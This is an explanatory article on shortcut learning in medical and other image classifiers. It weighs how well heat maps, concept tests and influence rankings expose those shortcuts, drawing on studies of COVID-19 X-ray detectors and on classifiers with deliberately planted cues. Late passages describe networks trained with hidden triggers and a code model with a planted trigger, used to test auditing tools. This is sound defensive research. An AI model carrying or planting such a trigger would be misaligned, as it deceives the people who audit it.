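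Some of the measured errors probably come from defective pictures rather than from the classifier. Seven people checked 699 generated pictures and found that about 16% of those the object detector had approved did not contain the object the classifier was meant to find. The program also keeps the pictures that cause the largest errors, which may well favour defective ones, so the true drop is likely to be smaller than the reported drop from 77% to 24%. Still, defective pictures probably don't explain all of it.

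Different models shared some weaknesses on these pictures. Sivakumar and colleagues repeated the search with six classifiers and looked for edits that were hardest for all six. The most common was a hot-air balloon, which met this test for 569 pictures. Three models not used in the search were 11.9 percentage points less accurate on those pictures than on other edited versions of the same originals. A telephone booth lowered their accuracy by 9.4 points, while a salt flat in the background made the object easier to recognise. The researchers found all of this by counting errors, without an explanation tool.

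## COVID-19 detectors that read the markings on chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, when laboratory tests for COVID-19 were in short supply in some places, research groups trained neural networks to detect the disease from chest X-rays. Many reported high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such detectors, found that they performed much worse on X-rays from other hospitals, and used explanation tools to investigate why.

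The published studies usually gave directions for building a detector rather than the finished network. Because training involves chance, the same directions can produce different networks. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, which covers the 2021 journal version, the team designed one typical detector, made small changes to it, and audited hundreds of detectors in total.

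### One source for positive X-rays, another for negative ones

COVID-19 was new, so few X-rays of it existed. DeGrave and colleagues assembled their first dataset much as the published studies had. The 408 positive images, from 262 patients, came from a GitHub collection of pictures from scientific papers and websites. The 112,120 negative images, from 30,805 patients, came from one American hospital, the NIH Clinical Center, and were taken before the pandemic.

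Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. Chest X-rays usually carry a small letter that marks the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the sources. Some GitHub images also had arrows, while the hospital's images had none. The Allen School (2021), the computer science school where the three researchers worked, calls this situation worst-case confounding.

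In the waterbird photographs, 5% of the training images conflicted with the shortcut, but none of the training X-rays did, so worst-group training would have had no conflicting group to work on. Another common remedy is to train a network to ignore which source an image came from. DeGrave and colleagues point out that this can't work here either, because the source and the diagnosis are the same label, so a network that ignored one would have to ignore the other.

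### Half the performance disappears

The second dataset, from the Valencia region of Spain, had 1,596 positive images from several hospitals and 96,270 negative images from one hospital. Detectors trained on the first dataset did very well on held-out images from that dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images.

The researchers measured performance by AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0. Losing half of the performance above guessing would take a perfect detector down to 0.75. In its account, the Allen School says more loosely that accuracy fell by half. Accuracy would be a poor measure for the first dataset, because a program that called every X-ray negative would be right 99.6% of the time.

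DeGrave and colleagues had expected the Spanish data to be safer for training, because a single research team had published both the positive and negative images and the hospitals were in the same region. But detectors trained on it also did well on held-out Spanish images and badly on the American and GitHub ones. The positive images came from more hospitals than the negative ones and from a different period, which apparently left enough differences between the two sets for the detectors to use.

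The researchers then tested other explanations for the drop:

- **The network was too large.** Large networks may be more prone to learning shortcuts, so they tried an older, simpler network and a linear model on top of fixed image features. Neither generalised better.
- **The labelling scheme was at fault.** The main detector learned 14 other chest findings alongside COVID-19. Training with a simpler scheme did not help.
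- **The disease looked different.** Pictures in scientific papers tend to show obvious disease, whereas a Spanish patient could test positive and have normal-looking lungs. The researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the drop remained.

These checks make a shortcut the best explanation, but they don't rule out others, because unfamiliar scanners and image processing can lower any network's accuracy. To show that the detectors relied on irrelevant features, the researchers had to identify the features and change them.

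### Heat maps and generated X-rays

The attribution maps, made with a method related to the gradient map, sometimes highlighted the lungs, where signs of COVID-19 appear, but they also frequently highlighted the side markers, the arrows and the edges of the image. In one positive X-ray the brightest areas were the bottom corners, and in another the only highlighted area was the diaphragm. Radiologists don't normally look for COVID-19 in any of these places. The researchers thought the edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart reflected differences in how the patients were positioned.

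Their second tool generated counterfactual images. They trained one network, G, to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones, and another, F, to do the reverse. Two more networks, the critics, learned to distinguish the generated pictures from real ones, while G and F learned to fool them. With only that goal, G could replace the patient's X-ray with an unrelated positive one. Training therefore also penalised any difference between an X-ray and the version that came back after a round trip through both networks:

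total error = failure to fool the critics + average |F(G(*x*)) − *x*| + average |G(F(*y*)) − *y*|,

where *x* is a negative X-ray, *y* is a positive one, and the bars stand for the sum of the differences between pixels. The cheapest solution is to change whatever distinguishes the two groups and leave the rest of the picture alone.

In the generated pictures, the lungs were cloudier when the networks added COVID-19 and clearer when they removed it, as a radiologist would expect. But the networks also frequently added or removed side markers and annotations, and changed the brightness of the borders. The pictures showed what a "positive" marker looked like, whereas a heat map can only point to the marker in an existing picture.

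However, G and F learned from the two collections of X-rays and had no access to the detectors, so their changes showed only what a detector could use. To check whether the detectors did use these features, the researchers ran the generated pictures through them, and the detectors reliably gave the opposite diagnosis. The changes therefore included features the detectors relied on, but this test could not identify which ones because the lungs and the markers had changed together.

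### Swapping the markers

DeGrave and colleagues edited X-rays by hand to test whether the detectors relied on features outside the lungs. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image, leaving the lungs unchanged. They also moved the shoulders and collarbones in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images.

Pasting anything into an X-ray may change a network's output, so the researchers compared the effect of each edit with the effects of 1,000 random patches of the same size. They measured these effects in log odds. The odds of COVID-19 are its probability divided by the probability of no COVID-19, and adding 1 to the log odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

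| Edit | Change in log odds of COVID-19 | Effect on the odds | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive X-ray given the negative one's marker | −5.63 | divided by about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative X-ray given the positive one's marker | +13.85 | multiplied by about 1 million | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders of a negative X-ray moved to the top corners | +6.57 | multiplied by about 700 | 4 of 1,000 |

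The study gives the last column as p-values, calculated as (patches with a larger effect + 1) ÷ 1,001.

The edits showed that the markers caused changes in the detector's output, which the maps could not establish. The maps highlighted the lungs as well as the markers, so a person could have concluded from them that the detector relied mostly on the lungs and only slightly on the letter. Exchanging the letters changed nothing else in the images, and the output for both moved in the direction expected if the detector used the letters as a shortcut. The random patches rule out the possibility that any change of that size would have had the same effect. The maps also highlighted the diaphragm, but it had no comparable test, so its role remains a reasonable guess.

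These figures come from individual images, though. They show that a marker could have a very large effect, but not how much of the detector's overall performance depended on markers. Even multiplying the odds by a million might not change the diagnosis if the detector had already assigned it a probability close to 100%.

It is less clear whether anyone needed the explanation tools to suspect the markers. An earlier study had already found pneumonia detectors that used the text on X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues also averaged all the images in each collection, which requires no trained detector or explanation tool, and the averages showed the differences in markers and borders. Developers can look for such problems before training, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes free software for doing so. The shoulders are a better argument for the maps, since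 few people would think of moving a patient's shoulders unless something had drawn their attention there.

### Shortcuts that work at the next hospital too

DeGrave and colleagues concluded that a good score at a new hospital is not enough to validate a medical AI system, because some shortcuts work there too.

Their evidence was that networks that learned to recognise a patient's sex, or the direction the X-rays had passed through the chest, could still do so on the other dataset. If men made up more of the positive cases at both hospitals, a detector could improve its results at both by recognising men, and would appear to succeed on the external test. Some differences in positioning between positive and negative images also appeared in both datasets.

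They concluded from this that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19, because half of it had disappeared at new hospitals and shortcuts presumably accounted for some of the rest. This is plausible. They showed that some available shortcuts also work at new hospitals, but they did not measure how much the detectors gained from them. Some of the drop may also have been due to unfamiliar images rather than the loss of shortcuts.

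Detectors for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, provide a clearer case. Doctors often treat the condition by inserting a tube called a chest drain. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier finding by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues that a pneumothorax detector had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. Other hospitals use drains too, so an external test could easily produce the same inflated score. But the patients who most need the detector are those with an unnoticed collapsed lung, who have no drain.

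Testing a model separately on images with and without drains exposes this problem without any explanation tool, but someone has to think of drains first and label them. A heat map might lead someone to think of them, because a tube is easy to see. It would help much less with sex, age or race. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists these among the attributes that networks can exploit through cues people do not notice.

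### Ten detectors on better data

If mixing sources was the main problem, detectors trained on positive and negative X-rays from the same hospitals should perform better at a new hospital. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) retrained ten published designs on 20,515 X-ray examinations from a British national database, 8,337 of them positive. They left hospitals in the Leeds area out of the training data and tested the detectors on X-rays from Leeds and a collection from Granada in Spain.

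| Test images | Number | AUROC, worst to best of the ten detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Held out from the British database | 824 | 0.63 to 0.75 |
| Leeds | 11,204 | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| Granada | 852 | 0.59 to 0.71 |

The detectors did about as well in Leeds as on the British database, with no steep drop, but this fair test gave much lower scores than earlier ones. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) had tested one of the same designs, COVID-Net, on the open dataset that many developers used. COVID-Net scored above 0.93 there, then dropped steeply on outside data. Retrained on the British database, it scored 0.72 in Leeds. The British patients were probably harder to diagnose, so not all of the difference is due to shortcuts.

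Even the best detector would have been of limited use. About two-thirds of its positive results in Leeds were wrong. Other kinds of pneumonia caused much of the error, and its AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.88 among a subset of patients without them. In Granada it missed about 94% of the cases radiologists had graded as mild and 33% of the severe ones. The Granada results are harder to interpret because that hospital counted an X-ray as positive only if the patient had tested positive within 24 hours of it, while the British definition accepted a positive test from 14 days before the X-ray to 28 days after.

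Shortcuts may have remained even in these data. Of the positive training images, 83% were taken from front to back, compared with 65% of the negative ones. The best detector also gave more false positives on that view. Hospitals generally use it for patients who are too ill to stand, so a test on images from other hospitals might not reveal the shortcut. Heat maps highlighted the lungs, but also heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations. Harkness and colleagues did not swap or erase these other features to see whether the output changed.

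The researchers tried to fix the problem by cropping the X-rays to the lungs before training. The models then performed slightly worse in Leeds, and the best design's error rate on patients with other kinds of pneumonia rose from 40% to 51%. The researchers suspect that cropping had removed useful shortcuts, such as annotations. It could not remove tubes or differences in bone density, which lie within the part of the image that was kept.

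Okada, Umemura and colleagues (2024), in *"KAIZEN" method realizing implementation of deep-learning models for COVID-19 CT diagnosis*, had more success with CT scans. They collected scans from patients with COVID-19, other lung diseases or normal lungs at 12 Japanese emergency centres. Their two models scored about 0.95 on 406 patients from two hospitals reserved for external testing. Four hospitals had installed the system. CT scans show far more detail than X-rays, so better data collection can't fully explain the better results.

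### Should explanation be a condition of clinical use?

DeGrave and colleagues also concluded that explanation should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. Their results only partly support this. Testing on the Spanish X-rays exposed the failure without any explanation tool, and that was reason enough to keep the detectors out of hospitals. The tools helped diagnose the failure, which is useful for collecting better data. They might also reveal a shortcut that still works at new hospitals and so doesn't lower the external test score.

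But every detector in the study was faulty, so the study could not show how often the explanation tools would wrongly flag a sound detector. Developers could also easily meet a requirement to provide explanations by supplying too few to reveal a fault. Janizek told the Allen School that a detector can seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that problems become clear only after looking at many.

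Hospitals might instead show doctors a heat map beside each prediction, in the hope that they will notice when the model looks in the wrong place. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether such maps contain the necessary information. They trained two networks on the NIH X-rays and examined 303,768 decisions by each, at the NIH, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. For each map they calculated

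enrichment = (share of the highlighting that falls on the chest) ÷ (share of the picture that the chest occupies),

which is 1 if the highlighting is spread evenly. If maps exposed errors, false alarms should have had lower enrichment than correct findings. In general they did not. Adding enrichment to an error detector based on the model's confidence never raised that detector's AUROC by more than 0.011. For one network, the relation between enrichment and correctness even reversed between the NIH and Hanoi, so a rule fitted at the first made error detection worse at the second.

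Confidence, a simpler check, worked better than enrichment. In Hanoi, 56.6% of that network's positive findings were wrong. Keeping the half with the highest confidence lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it to 50.3%. Enrichment probably helped less because a confident false alarm comes from something in the chest that resembles disease, and a map of it looks as reasonable as a map of real disease.

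This is strong evidence against using the location of highlighting as an automatic warning, but Chapagai and colleagues tested only that one summary of each map and did not ask radiologists to use the maps. They do cite a randomised study in which explanations failed to protect clinicians from a systematically biased model. None of this rules out using maps as DeGrave and colleagues did, to look for a pattern across many images and then test it. Sensible requirements for clinical use would therefore include external tests, separate scores for relevant groups of patients, and experiments on any suspected shortcuts, which explanation tools can help to find.

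### Shortcuts in newer models

Image generators now make such experiments easier. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) built *RoentMod*, a tool that adds a disease to a real X-ray from a written prompt while mostly preserving the patient's anatomy. They used it on normal X-rays to test four pretrained models, including two foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks). Adding one disease raised the models' predictions for other diseases. In ElixrB, one of the foundation models, the predictions for pneumonia and fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 percentile points. The models seem to have learned that patients with one abnormality tend to have others.

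Unlike the networks G and F, this tool changes the disease that the user names, so it is better at testing a suspected shortcut than at finding an unknown one. Radiologists judged 93% of the edited pictures realistic, but for most other diseases, 35% to 50% of the pictures also showed an enlarged heart that nobody had requested, so a model that reported one would often have been right. Training a new model on edited as well as real X-rays reduced its reliance on unrelated diseases and improved its scores on five of six diseases in external tests. It also made the model too unlikely to report a second disease when one was already present, because each edited picture had been given only one.

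Evidence of shortcuts from models' internal activations is weaker so far. Pedersen and colleagues trained small classifiers on the activations at 17 points in MedCLIP, a model that matches X-rays to medical text, and measured each classifier's confidence that an image showed pneumothorax. Confidence on positive images rose in the later layers, where earlier work had found that localised shortcuts emerge, and they interpret this as a sign that the model relies on chest drains. But confidence also rose on positive images without drains, and the final AUROC was only slightly higher with drains (0.840 against 0.812). They inspected five images that software had labelled as having no drain and found drains in three.

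One of the simplest tests is to have a model predict something the image can't show. Researchers led by Dartmouth Health found that models seemed able to tell from knee X-rays whether a patient drank beer. We can conclude without a heat map that such a model is using something other than the knee.

Much less is known about products in use. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of the COVID-19 detectors was probably rare or nonexistent, though several hospitals had installed COVID-Net for unclear purposes. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025), a review of radiology models at new sites, found losses of up to 24% in specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom a model correctly clears. These losses may come from shortcuts or other differences between hospitals.

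AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports an analysis of AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved or cleared by December 5, 2025. Of the 1,059 used in radiology, three had a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start of the study. This leaves outsiders with few public results they could use to check whether the other devices rely on shortcuts, but it doesn't show that they do.

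## Planted image faults and a blinded test of the people looking for them

Adebayo and colleagues trained both faulty and fault-free image classifiers, so they could measure false alarms, which DeGrave and colleagues could not. They also asked 200 people to judge classifiers, some with explanations and some without.

### Making a classifier faulty on purpose

Each classifier placed a child in one of five stages of development from a hand X-ray, graded arthritis from a knee X-ray, or recognised ten breeds of dog. The researchers made a classifier faulty by adding one cue to the training images of a single class. The cue was a hospital tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes or a blurred background. For example, they pasted the tag onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

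A network may ignore a cue in its training data, so the researchers checked each classifier with a spurious score. They took images without the cue that the classifier had assigned to other classes, added the cue, and calculated

spurious score = (images that moved to the linked class) ÷ (all images tested).

Suppose a classifier assigns 200 untagged X-rays to stages other than "pre-puberty", and adding the tag changes its prediction to "pre-puberty" for 180 of them. Its score is 0.90. A classifier counted as faulty if it scored above 0.85, and as normal only if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and every class. The score is a counterfactual test, so computing it requires no explanation tool.

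### Three ways a tool can succeed or fail

The researchers compared attribution maps using the structural similarity index, which measures how alike two pictures look and equals 1 if they are identical. They counted scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

The known-fault measure compares a faulty classifier's map of a tagged X-ray with the correct map, on which only the tag is bright, so a high similarity score is good. The cause-for-concern measure is for an engineer who doesn't suspect a fault. It compares a faulty and a normal classifier's maps of the same untagged X-ray. A high score is bad because the engineer gets no warning if, for example, both maps highlight the finger joints. The false-alarm measure compares the two classifiers' maps of the same tagged X-ray, and a high score is also bad. A more direct version compares the normal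 classifier's map with the map on which only the tag is bright.

### The tools

Four of the tools were gradient-based attribution methods. One was the plain gradient map. Another, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to each of 50 copies of the picture and averages their gradient maps, which removes some of the speckle.

Integrated gradients deals with the problem that the gradient is close to zero when a network is already certain. It starts from a baseline, here a black picture, fades the real picture in, and averages the gradient along the way:

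score of a pixel = (its brightness − its brightness in the baseline) × (average gradient during the fade).

Suppose a pixel raises the output by 2 per unit of brightness until its brightness reaches 0.5, and has no effect beyond that. At full brightness the gradient is 0, so a gradient map leaves the pixel dark. As brightness goes from 0 to 1, the average gradient is 1, because the gradient is 2 for the first half and 0 for the second. The pixel's score is the change in brightness times the average gradient, or 1 × 1 = 1, which equals the total amount the pixel added to the output.

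Guided backpropagation also computes a gradient back from the output, but discards negative values at the network's units. Its maps look cleaner than ordinary gradient maps.

The researchers used TCAV to test for concepts. An engineer collects pictures that contain a concept, such as the tag, and pictures that do not. A simple linear classifier learns to tell the two sets apart from the network's activations. Its weights form a concept activation vector, the direction in which activations move when the concept is present. TCAV then calculates how much a small step in that direction would raise the score for a class. Suppose there are only two activations, the vector is (0.6, 0.8), and the class score rises by 3 per unit of the first activation and by 1 per unit of the second. The sensitivity is then 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, which is positive, so more of the concept would raise the class score.

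The vector may not represent the concept the engineer had in mind. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that the linear classifiers that produce these vectors often separate the pictures accurately while relying heavily on some feature that merely accompanies the concept, which is the kind of shortcut the tool is meant to find.

Influence functions rank training images by their effect on one test image. They estimate how much the error on the test image would change if training had given slightly more weight to a particular training image:

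influence = −(gradient of test error) × (curvature of total error)⁻¹ × (gradient of that training image's error).

In this formula, the gradients are with respect to the model's weights. In a model with one weight, gradients of 2 and 3 and a curvature of 6 give −2 × 3 ÷ 6 = −1, so emphasizing that image more in training would reduce the test error. These estimates can be inaccurate for real networks, which have millions of weights. Adebayo and colleagues therefore trained a simpler linear model to imitate each network and calculated influence on the linear model instead. Its outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's, so the rankings describe the network only approximately.

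### Results for the tag, the stripes and the blur

The scores below are for hand X-rays.

| What the researchers compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tag:** faulty model's map and the correct map (high is good) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| **Tag:** both models' maps of an untagged image (high is bad) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
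| **Tag:** both models' maps of a tagged image (high is bad) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| **Tag:** normal model's map and the tag-only map (high is bad) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| **Blur:** faulty model's map and the correct map (high is good) | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| **Blur:** both models' maps of an unblurred image (high is bad) | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| **Blur:** both models' maps of a blurred image (high is bad) | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

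The maps were reasonably good at confirming a tag that someone already suspected, with known-fault scores of 0.47 to 0.88 across the three tasks. Results for the stripes were similar, with scores of 0.59 to 0.89 on the hand X-rays in the study's appendix. For the blur, no method scored above 0.35 on any task. However, the appendix also contains what appears to be the same measure for blurred hand X-rays under another name, with scores of 0.49 to 0.92. The difference is unexplained, so the study's conclusion about blur is less secure than its conclusion about tags.

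All four methods produced false alarms. On the dog photographs, the normal classifier's gradient map resembled the tag-only map slightly more (0.76) than the faulty classifier's did (0.71). An engineer using these maps to decide which classifier relied on the tag could easily have chosen the wrong one.

Some of this highlighting may be accurate. A classifier counts as normal if its prediction rarely moves to the linked class when the tag appears, but the tag may still change its probabilities a little. The same caution applies to *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025), which examines "explanatory inversion", where an explanation justifies a model's output after the fact instead of showing how the input produced it. In its image test, a bright pixel appears in the corner of every picture of one class, but only in the test set, so the network could not have learned to use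 it. In its text test, the word "peach" appears in most test sentences of one class. The tools still marked such cues as important. That is wrong if it means the network had learned a shortcut, but an unfamiliar pixel can still affect an output, and only removing it would show whether it did.

TCAV raised fewer false alarms. When the researchers tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, the scores distinguished faulty classifiers from normal ones, and normal classifiers showed no reliance on the cues. TCAV did not detect the blur even when they tested for it. When they used only medical concepts, such as the wrist and particular finger joints, the scores of faulty and normal classifiers did not differ significantly for any cue. The scores may still have differed slightly, but an engineer with a sensible list of medical concepts would probably have noticed nothing.

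A related tool, ACE, needs no list because it cuts pictures into segments and treats those as concepts. Its segmentation separated the tag from the rest of the picture in only 25% of the examples tested and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

The influence rankings could make a faulty classifier look sound. When the test image had a tag, more of the faulty classifier's top-ranked training images had the tag too, which is a useful clue for someone looking for tags. But the researchers had tagged only one class, so all of those tagged images came from that class. A common check on these rankings is the share of top-ranked images that belong to the test image's class, and the faulty classifiers scored higher on it than the normal ones.

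### Maps that barely depend on the model

Guided backpropagation was the best method at showing a known tag on hand X-rays, but its maps for faulty and normal classifiers were also the most alike. One explanation is that its maps depend mostly on the picture. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from output to input, and recomputed the maps. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that explains what the trained network learned should change.

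The plain gradient map changed, and so did the map from Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions using the last layer that still keeps track of position. The maps from guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, did not change however many layers the researchers randomised. The guided backpropagation maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model.

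With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the weights in several blocks of layers were randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative scores had lost nearly all resemblance to the original. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so features of the input image remain visible in the explanation. A person who saw the bird could easily have thought the explanation was still sound.

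In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training pictures and trained networks to memorise the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new pictures, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as it would for a network that could recognise the digit.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of pictures might explain these results. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network should use it and a random network will also respond to it. Similar maps therefore prove little about the method. Yona and Greenfeld instead made pictures that each combined two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the espresso for a network trained on this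 task, and both objects for a random network.

This shows that guided backpropagation's maps can depend on the model, so the 2018 result does not hold for every task. But an engineer checking an X-ray classifier cannot redesign the X-rays to suit the tool. On the hand X-rays, where the correct answer was known, guided backpropagation still produced very similar maps for models that relied on the tag and models that ignored it. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation check may be too weak to choose between methods, and suggest comparing them on artificial tasks designed for a particular use.

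### Why an ordinary image cannot reveal the tag

An engineer who doesn't suspect that a classifier responds to a tag may examine only pictures without one, and a better attribution method won't help with those. An attribution map scores the pixels of a single picture, so it can't highlight a tag that isn't there, however strongly the classifier would respond to one.

For integrated gradients this follows from the formula. If the corner of an untagged X-ray is black and the baseline is also black, the difference in brightness is zero, so the corner's score is zero for any model. LIME has the same problem if it hides patches by painting them black, because painting a black corner black doesn't change it. A plain gradient is not always zero there, but it measures the effect of slightly brightening single pixels, and a unit that responds only to whole letters may give no output with or without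 that change.

The missing tag can still affect the prediction, because a classifier may count its absence as evidence against the linked class. At best, a map could highlight the empty corner, and the engineer would have to guess what normally appears there. TCAV requires someone to name the tag, and influence functions require someone to choose a tagged test image, so these tools also depend on someone already suspecting the tag.

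Engineers sometimes find the cue by chance. About a fifth of the horse photographs had the copyright tag, so a person looking through enough heat maps would eventually see one with a bright corner. The cause-for-concern measure covers the harder case, in which the available images do not contain the cue.

### The blinded study

Of the 200 participants, 30 were machine-learning researchers, 21 were practitioners, another 50 were very familiar with the subject, and 99 had little or no familiarity with it. The experimenters randomly assigned participants to two groups and told only one group about possible shortcuts. Participants assessed dog-breed classifiers using SmoothGrad, TCAV, influence rankings or, as a control, the predictions alone. They rated how likely they would be to recommend each classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave their reasons.

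| Median recommendation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence rankings | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions alone | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants who had not been told about shortcuts did not reject the faulty classifier, whichever tool they used. Among those who had been told, only the TCAV users rejected it, with a median of 2. TCAV suited them because it scores a named concept, and they knew which kind of problem to look for.

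Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the tools were ineffective for people without a prior suspicion, but their table can be read slightly more favourably. Among participants who had not been told about shortcuts, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the median rating for the faulty classifier from 4 to 3, a statistically significant difference, and left it at 4 for the normal one. These tools may have made people more cautious about the faulty model specifically. Influence rankings lowered the median for both models, which suggests general doubt. Still, 3 is the middle of the scale, which would not stop a hospital from using a faulty classifier. A one-point difference is also hard to interpret, because participants who had been told about shortcuts but saw only predictions gave the normal classifier a median of 3 and the faulty one a 4.

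### Are the measures themselves reliable?

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) objected that the similarity scores are very hard to interpret. To show this, they invented an ideal tool that always highlighted the right thing and another that produced heat maps of pure noise. On the known-fault measure, the ideal tool scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965, so anyone who saw only the scores would think the noise was an excellent explanation of a known fault. On the cause-for-concern measure, the ideal tool scored 0.991 and the noise scored 0.996.

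Adebayo and colleagues had found that two images of random noise had a similarity below 0.00023, so the index presumably depends heavily on how researchers prepare the maps. They also do not report how similar the maps are for two normal classifiers trained from different random starting points. On untagged hand X-rays, the gradient maps of faulty and normal classifiers had a similarity of 0.37, which is weak by their own rule of thumb. Two normal classifiers could differ just as much, so this low similarity may not be a warning of a fault.

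Many researchers instead delete the parts of an input that a tool ranks highest and measure how far the model's confidence falls. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports this test on a network for finding security flaws in program code. Deleting the 20% of words that a gradient map ranked highest lowered the network's confidence from 100% to about 28%, but deleting a random 20% lowered it further, to about 12%. With so many words missing, the input no longer resembles anything from training, and the confidence can fall for reasons unrelated to the importance of the words.

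He and colleagues instead planted a trigger, trained the network to respond to it, and checked whether a tool highlighted the trigger more strongly as the response grew. Some methods, including integrated gradients, worked well on this test. But the test again measures whether a tool can show a fault whose location the researchers know.

Cardozo and colleagues used a prediction task instead of similarity. For each planted cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal classifiers of simple computer-generated shapes. They trained a second network on explanations from 70 of each to predict whether an explanation came from a faulty or a normal classifier. They then tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each, where guessing would be right half the time.

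| Shapes and planted cue | Integrated gradients | Influential training images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, small square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| Flat shapes, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| Flat shapes, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3D scenes, small square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| 3D scenes, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3D scenes, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

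So the explanations did contain information about the fault. Most surprisingly, this was true even of ordinary pictures with no cue, from classes unconnected with it. For these pictures, the heat maps revealed the kind of classifier at least 98% of the time for the 3D scenes and 59% to 69% of the time for the flat shapes. People looking at the same maps would see no obvious sign of a problem.

Adebayo and colleagues showed that people with no prior suspicion could not use the explanations to reject faulty models, but Cardozo and colleagues showed that the explanations did contain information about the fault. This does not yet give the engineer a way to find an unknown fault, because the second network needed explanations from 70 classifiers with the same planted cue, and nobody can train those without knowing the cue. The network also seems to have relied on side effects of the faulty training.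 On these unconnected pictures, the ideal tool's maps were the same for both kinds of classifier, and the network did no better than chance with them. It is unclear whether the same side effects would appear in larger networks trained on photographs or with a different cue.

### Comparing a model with its siblings

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, supplied the missing baseline. They trained 12 normal networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random starting points, and compared them with 24 networks that were abnormal in known ways. For each picture they calculated

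anomaly score = (average distance from the network's map to the normal maps) ÷ (average distance between the normal maps).

If the normal maps typically differ from each other by 0.20 and the new network's map differs from them by 0.30, the score is 1.5. A tool counted as detecting an abnormal network if the network's average score over 50 pictures was higher than every normal network's.

Besides four attribution methods, they tested caricatures, a form of feature visualisation. To make a caricature, a program measures the activations that a picture produces in one layer, then generates a new picture that produces a stronger version of them. The new picture exaggerates whatever that layer responds to in the original.

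The tools detected nearly all of the ten networks whose training had been very different, such as those trained on pictures with heavy noise. Most of those networks also had unusually low accuracy on ordinary test pictures, so an engineer would have had little need for the tools. The other 14 networks had faults more like those that a standard test misses. Of these, six had a hidden trigger that changed their answers, and four had trained on pictures with the class number printed in the corner.

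| Abnormal networks | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trigger (6) | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Printed class number (4) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One class missing from training (3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained with faces blurred (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Integrated gradients detected all four networks trained with printed numbers, and caricatures detected all six hidden triggers, using ordinary pictures. These results are better than the blinded study would suggest. But no tool was good at both, so an engineer would have to know which fault to expect before choosing a tool. The exact proportions mean little with so few networks of each kind. A high score shows only that a network is unusual, so someone would still have to find out why.

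Denain and Steinhardt therefore also used AUROC to test whether the anomaly score was higher for the pictures that caused the abnormal behaviour. The attribution methods scored 0.94 or above on pictures with the hidden trigger. For printed numbers, integrated gradients scored between 0.77 and 0.85 on three networks, but only 0.42 on the one that had seen a number on every training picture. Over half of all the results were between 0.4 and 0.6, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

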